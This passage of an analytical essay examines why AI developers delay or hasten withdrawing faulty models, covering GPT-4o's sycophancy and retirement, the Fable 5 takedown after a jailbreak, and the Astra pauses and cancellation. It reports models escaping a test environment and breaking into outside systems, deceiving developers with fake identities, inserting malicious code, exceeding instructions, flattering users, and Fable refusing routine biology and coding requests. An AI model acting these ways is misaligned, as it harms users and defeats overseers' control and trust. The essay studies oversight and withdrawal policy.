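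In early September, soon after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Turley confirmed on September 27 that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Users could still select GPT-4o, but it would no longer handle some of the conversations where it might do most harm. Many of its supporters saw this as a covert withdrawal, and it became one of their main complaints.

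### The growth goal of October 2025

In October Turley declared another "Code Orange," this time about growth. He wrote to all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

Usage had become harder to raise without changing the chatbot's personality. *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati, reported that big upgrades had once made usage surge, but that some staff noticed people responding differently to improvements in the chatbot. If greater intelligence no longer brings people back, a team with a usage target has more reason to work on personality.

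In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to make "better use of user signals," the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects, and the company said it had adjusted its training to avoid giving user feedback too much weight. OpenAI still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

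The growth goal created pressure to make GPT-4o's successors more like it, but none of this was an argument for keeping GPT-4o itself. OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality and credited feedback about GPT-4o for the warmer manner of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In deLeon's terms, the function was harder to end than the version.

### The retirement of February 2026

At a public question session in late October 2025, questions about GPT-4o far outnumbered all others. Altman said the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for the time being. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving subscribers 15 days' notice, half what it later gave for GPT-4.5.

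OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because the personality improvements users had asked for were in place and only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. The company said retiring it would let it concentrate on the models most people used, and did not mention harm in the announcement.

Officials gave different reasons in private. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that officials had discussed the harm in internal meetings. They were scrapping the model partly because they found its potential for harmful outcomes hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. Both sets of reasons may be true. Low use made it easier to act on the safety concern, and a company facing lawsuits over a model has good reason not to announce that it is withdrawing the model as dangerous. By the time it retired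 GPT-4o, OpenAI had a way to measure sycophancy, and *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy on the day it was removed.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1 percent of users was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal thought it could be hundreds of thousands. OpenAI had done a lot to keep this number small by offering GPT-4o only to users paying at least $20 a month and making them select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the option, which is still a small minority.

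GPT-4o remained available through the API, which some users used to set up their own versions. On February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. The newest remaining version dated from November 2024, before the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI plans to remove the rest in January 2027.

#### What users said they were losing

Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. He credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said it had made her more confident and warned that removing it could lead to suicides. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot.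 She expected some users to grieve for the model as they would for a friend.

Nobody can work out the model's net effect from such testimony or from the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions that the Human Line Project, a victims' group, had compiled. Most of those cases involved GPT-4o, but in both sources people came forward because something dramatic had happened to them. OpenAI and some experts also say it is unclear how often the model caused an illness that would not have developed anyway. For the decision to withdraw GPT-4o, though, the relevant comparison was with GPT-5, which did better in the Stanford psychiatrists' test. But the change itself distressed people who had done nothing wrong and had little say in it.

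### The Keep4o movement

Users who wanted the model back organized on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, from 6,270 accounts and in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, and about 40 percent of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it.

| Reason | Share of the posts that gave one |
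|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public interest and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared history | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons. Attachment was the most common reason, but most posts that gave a reason did not mention it, so it would be wrong to describe the whole movement as people attached to a chatbot.

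Nearly half of the classified posts contained a specific demand. In 46 percent of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they asked for access to GPT-4o. In 21 percent, they objected to changes in how the model behaved, such as the switching of sensitive conversations to another model. Only 12 percent concerned notice periods or the quality of the replacement, and 1 percent concerned compensation or similar redress. This suggests that longer notice alone would not have satisfied the movement, though it might have helped people who never posted.

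The figures are rough. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons. On 200 posts, a human researcher's labels and those chosen by a majority of five models overlapped by 72 percent on average. The average account also wrote ten posts, so the most committed users are overrepresented and the posts can't show how typical GPT-4o users felt.

Wu's timeline helps test the dependence view. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, above its level in August 2025, and petitions gathered more than 20,000 signatures. OpenAI restored the model in August but still retired it in February, so the volume of protest doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the hashtag was only forming in August and much of the early anger appeared elsewhere, such as in Altman's question session on Reddit.

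### Lawsuits before and after the retirement

By early February 2026 a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Lawyers for the plaintiffs credited the suits with pushing the company to act, though one of them, Jay Edelson, said it should have acted sooner. The timing is consistent with the suits having had an influence, and the internal concern about containing harm would naturally include legal exposure, but no public evidence shows how much the suits influenced the decision.

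New claims continued after OpenAI withdrew the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a woman's allegation in April that her former partner used GPT-4o to produce false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June over a suicide, alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic and to keep users hooked.

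State governments then sued too, Florida in June and eight more states on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the attorneys general treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. They compare these claims to the ones that states had recently settled with Meta. The public record supports a weaker version of these allegations, that OpenAI trained on what users liked, watched how often they returned, and discounted warnings about the result. It doesn't show that anyone set out to make people dependent.

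### Five views and four decisions

The table rates how well each view explains each decision, on the public evidence.

| View | Releasing HH | Going back only to GG | Restoring GPT-4o | Retiring GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Poorly: the update was new | Poorly: GG was a month old | Poorly: no known staff campaign to restore it | Poorly: no known internal opposition |
| Incentive | Well: return rates outweighed testers' doubts | Fairly well: OpenAI kept gains it valued | Unclear | Poorly: little usage was at stake |
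| Turnover | Not applicable | Poorly: no better version was ready | Poorly: users rejected the successor | Well, with help from OpenAI |
| Dependence | Weakly: test users liked HH but had not asked for it | Weakly: complaints favored withdrawal | Very well | Poorly: protest failed |
| Perception | Well: no test for sycophancy | Partly: OpenAI saw the flattery but not the scale of harm | Weakly: the fault was public | Poorly: OpenAI could measure the fault |

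The release is good evidence that a company can put usage measures ahead of the concerns of people who notice a fault, but OpenAI was deciding whether to launch HH, so nobody yet had a deployed version to defend. It also shows that the incentive and perception views can both describe the same event, because the flattering version scored better on the measures OpenAI did have. Facebook's ranking change went wrong in a similar way.

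The decision to keep GG comes closest to internal resistance to a withdrawal. The company knew this version was too flattering and could have gone back to an older one, but kept it for its abilities. However, the Times does not report who argued for GG or whether anyone argued against it. Executives could have made the same decision without pressure from a product team, by weighing better coding against annoying flattery and underestimating the flattery.

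The restoration shows the effect of user pressure about as clearly as a single case can. Users publicly demanded the model back before OpenAI reversed its decision, and OpenAI cited their demand. Only paying users regained access, which is consistent with resource dependence theory because they supply money and can cancel. OpenAI's usage measures may have amplified the pressure, since complaints matter more to a company that tracks how many users return each day. But even a company that ignored usage figures might have relented after removing, without warning, a model people relied on.

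The turnover view fits the retirement itself well. By then the successor was ready, few people still used GPT-4o, and no source describes staff trying to save it. In November 2025 an OpenAI technical employee who posts as Roon wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon," then deleted the post. But OpenAI had helped reduce the model's use by changing the default, charging for access and putting the model in a submenu. Even so, the retirement took six months, after OpenAI had first tried to do it in a day. People tend to leave conversational uses slowly, so without those steps it might have taken much longer.

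GPT-4o left ChatGPT about nine and a half months after the April weekend when OpenAI recognized the sycophancy. Internal interests plausibly account for part of the first hundred days, when the company kept GG as the default, and user pressure explains most of the rest.

Internal records could change this assessment, especially the messages about HH before its launch, any proposal to roll back to a version before GG, and the forecasts of cancellations that executives saw in August. If a product team predicted heavy losses but few subscribers had actually left, the restoration would look less like a response to user pressure alone. It would also help to know whether anyone's pay depended on the number of daily users, and how often GPT-4o conversations went wrong compared with those of other models.

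Courts have begun to release some of OpenAI's internal messages. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) reported that those unsealed in September 2026 came from a copyright case and concerned the threat that AI products posed to publishers. The consolidated California cases are more likely to produce records about GPT-4o, because the plaintiffs there have to show what the company knew and when.

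## Stops that came quickly: new models, unreleased models and government orders

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for more than nine months after OpenAI recognized that it flattered people. But in June 2026 a government order took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline in one evening. Over the next few months, OpenAI twice halted training and then dropped a model it had planned to release. If people inside AI companies can usually protect a model, these quick stops need explaining.

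The two best-known early cases involved very little money. In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from the people it talked to, on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft pulled it after 16 hours. In November 2022 Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, and closed it three days later because scientists had shown that it wrote convincing nonsense. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained publicly about the closure. But Meta gave up only a free demonstration, and it left the model available to researchers. Nobody had built much on either product, as O'Brien and colleagues noted when they predicted that reluctance to withdraw models would grow as dependence on them increased.

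### Fable 5: offline three days after launch

Much more was at stake with Fable 5. Since April 2026 Anthropic had offered Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organizations. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to everyone. The new model had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, with filters meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

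Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else, then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models, so someone who held the dependence view would have expected it to defend Fable.

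Events moved quickly on June 12 (all times are Eastern):

- In the early part of the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, an official told Axios. They failed.
- At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat."
- At 5:21 p.m., a directive arrived from the Commerce Department.
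- By about 10 p.m., both models were offline.

The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the country. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still running.

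The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent called this a "bad decision." A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable's export a security threat. But according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the government had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organization's access to Mythos.

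Whichever account is right, Anthropic kept the model running when officials asked it to stop and withdrew it when they ordered it to. The models were offline less than five hours after the directive arrived. Between noon and ten that night, the model, staff and customers stayed the same, and the evidence hardly changed. The company had therefore kept the model running because it was unwilling to withdraw it, not because of engineering obstacles, at least in the case of a three-day-old model.

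#### Whether the jailbreak justified withdrawal

Anthropic's unwillingness may have been reasonable. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find without a jailbreak. Anthropic, the US and UK governments and several outside groups had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most of what the safeguards block.

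Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It suspects that no developer can currently block every jailbreak, so it tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and monitors for misuse. It argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers." It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

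This argument depends on whether Fable was comparable to models already on sale. If every model has narrow jailbreaks and none unlocks anything special, singling out Fable makes little sense. But a narrow jailbreak is more serious if the model behind the safeguards is far more dangerous. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic, which had itself said that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, replied that this jailbreak unlocked nothing unique to Mythos.

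According to Politico, officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof." Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. She said the researchers had asked questions that anyone defending a system would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude. The source said the government would never have issued the order if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had fixed it or paused access.

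The jailbreak may not have been the government's main concern. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported worries that an organization linked to China had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied any connection. June 12 is therefore a better example of how fast a developer can act than of how it responds to a fault it acknowledges.

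It is also unclear whether Amodei was protecting the company's interests when he called the problem minor. The upcoming share listing gave him an obvious reason to do so, but he may have sincerely believed it, and at least one outside expert agreed with him. His response to good evidence might have settled the question, but Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The reports do not describe sales or product staff lobbying to keep Fable. According to Kahn, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, speculated that safety-minded employees at Anthropic might even welcome the order because it could slow AI development.

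#### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. The group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

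Fable came back with extra safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and sent them to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would go to Opus 4.8 and said it would try to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests. The dispute thus ended with limits on what the model would do, a milder correction than removal. When officials told Anthropic to fix the model or remove it, only removal was possible at once, because Anthropic could not have built and tested those safeguards in 90 minutes.

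Customers had little time to become dependent on Fable. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a former White House cyber official who expected some frustration, but it described many companies as ready to experiment with the models rather than reliant on them. The suspension lasted about 19 days, or 4 percent of the 16 months that a typical model stays in service, though nobody at Anthropic could have known on June 12 that it would be so short.

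### When a developer's own researchers lose a model

Axios reported that the directive affected people at Anthropic immediately, because many of its foreign-born employees need its models for their work. It did not bar American employees, so some members of a research team could have been allowed to use a tool that their colleagues weren't.

This reliance is growing. OpenAI expects models soon to do most of its security work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has also simulated the traffic its staff generate with Codex, its coding agent, to try to forecast how Astra, a model it released in September 2026, might misbehave. A company that withdraws a model from internal use as well as from sale therefore loses research time in addition to revenue, and it loses more time when the model is better. The people who lose that time are some of the company's most valued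 employees.

A developer can usually withdraw a model from customers and let its researchers keep using it, so Anthropic is unlikely to have resisted on June 12 mainly to protect its research. Officials first asked it to take the models off the market, which would probably have let staff continue using them. When Anthropic held out, it received an order that covered foreign employees too. It might have expected this, since the administration had already threatened export controls.

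### OpenAI's pauses in training and internal use

OpenAI's decisions that summer are a better test of resistance from researchers, because the model had no customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

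It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Astra, then unreleased, having reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a pause on all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A significant share of that work was still paused on August 18. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first, so other researchers waited longer.

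OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use.

OpenAI had easy arguments for continuing development. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the head of a security company who said that open-weight models already have similar abilities and that criminals use them. O'Brien and colleagues had expected firms to reason this way. Anthropic was not pausing, and maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused even though its closest rival did not, which is some evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible.

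No public account describes researchers fighting the pauses, though OpenAI wrote the most detailed accounts. Researchers may also have accepted these pauses more easily than a product manager would accept a permanent withdrawal, because they had much less to lose. Work that met the security rules continued, and everyone could expect the rest to resume. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after announcing the pause.

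OpenAI paused training again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It said it would resume only once confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

#### The model that customers were already using

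The two models involved in the Hugging Face incident were GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model that summer, and one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI kept offering Sol, which was still its leading public model on September 1, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI could defend keeping Sol available. It said later tests indicated that the safeguards around its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. So the version customers used was arguably sound, even though the model without those safeguards was not. In a later experiment with decoy targets, Sol tried to break into systems outside its assigned task in 56 percent of tests when OpenAI left the safeguards off, while Astra never did.

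The inertia and dependence views also predict this outcome, since OpenAI kept a model with customers available behind filters instead of withdrawing it. Sol had both customers and safeguards, so we can't tell which led OpenAI to keep it. OpenAI also ran the reassuring tests itself. An outside test of Sol with its public safeguards in place would help. If the safeguards failed and OpenAI still kept Sol available, customers or revenue would be the likelier explanation.

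### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). The model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

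OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI had tests of the relevant behavior for GPT-6.1 and a standard the model had to meet, whereas it had released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 without a test for sycophancy. This supports the perception view's claim that companies act on faults they can measure, though OpenAI was also under far more public pressure by then, after months of incidents.

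Abandoning GPT-6.1 was a limited loss for OpenAI. The company had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks and had added GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. It also plans to build future versions from the same base model as GPT-6.1, so it kept much of its investment.

On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, it used fake identities to deceive developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

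OpenAI dropped an unreleased model over bad test results but kept selling a released model that also had troubling results. The company may require better results to release a model than to keep one in use, which would suggest that deployed models do acquire some protection. Or GPT-6.1 may simply have been worse than the released model. Telling these explanations apart would require scores for both models on the same tests.

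### Time in use, alternatives and who gave the order

The table includes GPT-5.6 Sol as a contrast, since OpenAI did not withdraw it.

| Model | Time in public use | Alternative for its users | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 16 hours | None, but nobody relied on it | Microsoft | Removed |
| Galactica | 3 days | None, but nobody relied on it | Meta | Demonstration closed |
| Fable 5 | 3 days | Claude Opus 4.8 | US government, after Anthropic declined a request | Offline for about 19 days |
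| Astra | None | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Some internal work paused for weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not released |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A few weeks at most before the incident | Older OpenAI models | OpenAI | Stayed in use |

No developer in the table stopped a model that the public had used for more than three days. The cases therefore provide almost no evidence on whether resistance grows as a model ages. They also don't include a model that people needed and could not replace.

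The five stops cover three of the eight possible combinations of a model's age (new or established), whether an alternative was available, and who ordered the stop (the developer or a government). Tay and Galactica were new and had no alternative, and their developers chose to take them down. Astra and GPT-6.1 were also new and stopped by their developers, but they had alternatives. Fable was new and had an alternative, but the government ordered the stop. None of the five stops involved an established model.

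The Pentagon's removal of Claude partly fills that gap. The same administration ordered both removals, but the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, while Anthropic took Fable offline in an evening. An order may therefore determine whether a model is removed, while dependence on the model affects how long removal takes. But the Pentagon was a customer changing suppliers, whereas Anthropic was a developer switching off its own product. Trump had also given the Pentagon six months, perhaps because the military depended on Claude, while officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

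Government pressure may have influenced even the voluntary stops. Companies that saw a rival lose its best model overnight have a new reason to act before they are ordered to. After the Fable order, one person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House." DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners before their release in July. In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

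The public record is also incomplete, and it may undercount both quick stops and refusals. Companies can drop unreleased models without telling anyone, and refusals can stay just as private. Anthropic's refusal became public because the government followed it with an order, and outsiders might never have heard of it otherwise.

### Weak resistance, or resistance that had not yet formed

The quick stops could mean that people inside AI companies rarely resist withdrawing a model. They could also mean that resistance is weak only before others depend on the model or when the law requires withdrawal. Both explanations fit most of these cases.

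The four voluntary stops are only slight evidence that resistance is weak everywhere, rather than only before dependence forms, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Fable is left out because of the government order. Suppose developers quickly stop 90 percent of faulty new or unreleased models if resistance is weak everywhere, and 80 percent if it is weak only before dependence forms. Each quick stop then multiplies the odds in favor of "weak everywhere" by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and four of them multiply the odds by about 1.6. Someone who started out thinking "weak everywhere" was 50 percent likely would end up thinking it was about 62 percent likely.

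A quick, voluntary withdrawal of a flagship model that customers had used for six months would be much stronger evidence. If its probability were 90 percent under one explanation and 20 percent under the other, one such case would raise the same person's confidence in the first explanation from 50 to 82 percent.

Neither explanation quite fits Fable. Anthropic refused to withdraw it after three days, when customers had barely begun to rely on it. One reason may be that a company can have a great deal to lose before anyone has built on a model, since by Zhang and colleagues' figures a new model has most of its revenue still ahead of it. Resistance over expected revenue should be strongest around launch and come mainly from executives, while resistance from teams whose work relies on the model should build over the following months. In the accounts of June 12, chief executive Amodei personally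 turned down the request, which looks more like resistance over expected revenue, though he may simply have thought the government was wrong.

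## Arrangements meant to make withdrawal easier

A government order took Fable 5 offline in one evening. A developer that finds a fault in a model its customers have used for six months will usually have no such order, so how quickly it withdraws the model will depend on what it arranged before launch. Developers have rarely withdrawn an established model over a fault, so most of the evidence on which preparations help comes from experiments and other industries.

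### Thresholds fixed before launch

Once a model is earning money, people involved with it can always argue that the latest evidence isn't serious enough to justify withdrawing it. Setting a threshold for withdrawal before launch is meant to settle that argument early. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires the same abilities to design. The company then calls an emergency meeting, maintains access for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to its previous model.

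In the experiments by Boulding and colleagues, this worked much better when the executives had not written the rule themselves.

Most of the rules that AI developers have published for themselves concern launches. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical level also requires safeguards during development. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI gave a model, Astra, that rating for the first time.

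Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for deployed models that turned out to need stronger safeguards. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would first take interim measures, such as blocking responses or using a weaker model for the dangerous subject. If several measures were equally safe, it would choose the one customers would notice least. If none was adequate, it promised to "de-deploy the model" and substitute a less capable one, though it expected to need to do so only rarely.

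Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February of that year. Version 3.4, in effect since July, contains no explicit rule for withdrawing a deployed model. Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing deployment to make its models safer, but it commits to delays only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, allowing itself to loosen its requirements if a rival had already released a comparable model, as Fortune (2025) reported.

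These changes make company thresholds look more like the rules that executives wrote for themselves than the rules that worked. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic set up, so the board can weaken a promise to withdraw a model.

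However, a company sometimes has good reason to revise a threshold. OpenAI began preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had broken into outside systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so one about pathogens would not have addressed GPT-4o's flattery.

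### An official outside the product line

Bringing in a new decision maker also helped in those experiments. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety official who could order a withdrawal without approval from anyone responsible for sales or usage. None of the three leading American developers clearly gives one person that power.

OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, corporate governance bodies review a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable.

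| Developer | Who can block a launch | Who can withdraw a model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Presumably leadership, which has committed to reassessing safeguards |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Presumably the same two, who approve regular reports on deployed models |
| Google DeepMind | Governance bodies that review the safety case | Presumably the same bodies, since the safety case can change after launch |

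The right-hand column is partly inference, because these documents describe launches in much more detail than withdrawals. The missing detail matters even if the same people decide both, because a disagreement between two executives blocks a launch, which needs their approval, but leaves a deployed model in use, since it needs no new approval.

A developer could remove this bias by making approval expire, and Anthropic comes fairly close to doing so. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, in which it must explain why their benefits justify their risks. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create. But a fault discovered the week after a report might not be considered until the next one, months later, unless someone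 raises it sooner.

#### Giving many people the power to stop

O'Brien and colleagues describe a different approach, based on a cord that any worker on Toyota's assembly lines could pull to pause production. Amazon adapted the idea by letting customer service agents take a product off sale after reports of defects. In one of the AI scenarios O'Brien and colleagues describe, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the night team shuts the model down without asking anyone.

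Giving more people the power to stop a model can lead to more false alarms. Suppose 20 employees can each stop it, and each has a 30 percent chance of acting on a real fault and a 1 percent chance per year of trying to stop it by mistake. If they act independently, somebody will almost certainly stop a faulty model, but the chance of at least one mistaken stop each year is 18 percent. If two of the 20 have to act, the yearly chance of a mistaken stop falls to under 2 percent, and they still catch 99 percent of real faults.

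Real colleagues share information and managers and might make the same mistakes, so they would catch fewer faults than this. Even so, requiring a second person looks like an easy safeguard to add. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend matching the response to the evidence, with a low threshold for adding a filter and a high one for a shutdown. Staff would learn to ignore alarms if there were too many.

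#### Capture of the safety office

A safety official can gradually come to depend on the product line for budget, staff and promotion, and the company can reorganize the official's office. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Outsiders had trouble establishing whether the team still existed.

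Outside reviewers are harder for a company to reorganize than internal ones. Anthropic promises that some of its Risk Reports will be reviewed by people who have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships there, and the Trust has to approve these reviewers. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organizations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among the protocols. These reviewers can produce evidence that the product team did not select, the kind that managers at Facebook and Robodebt were able to ignore or withhold. However, an executive can still read the evidence and keep the model running.

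### Rewards and protection for people who report faults

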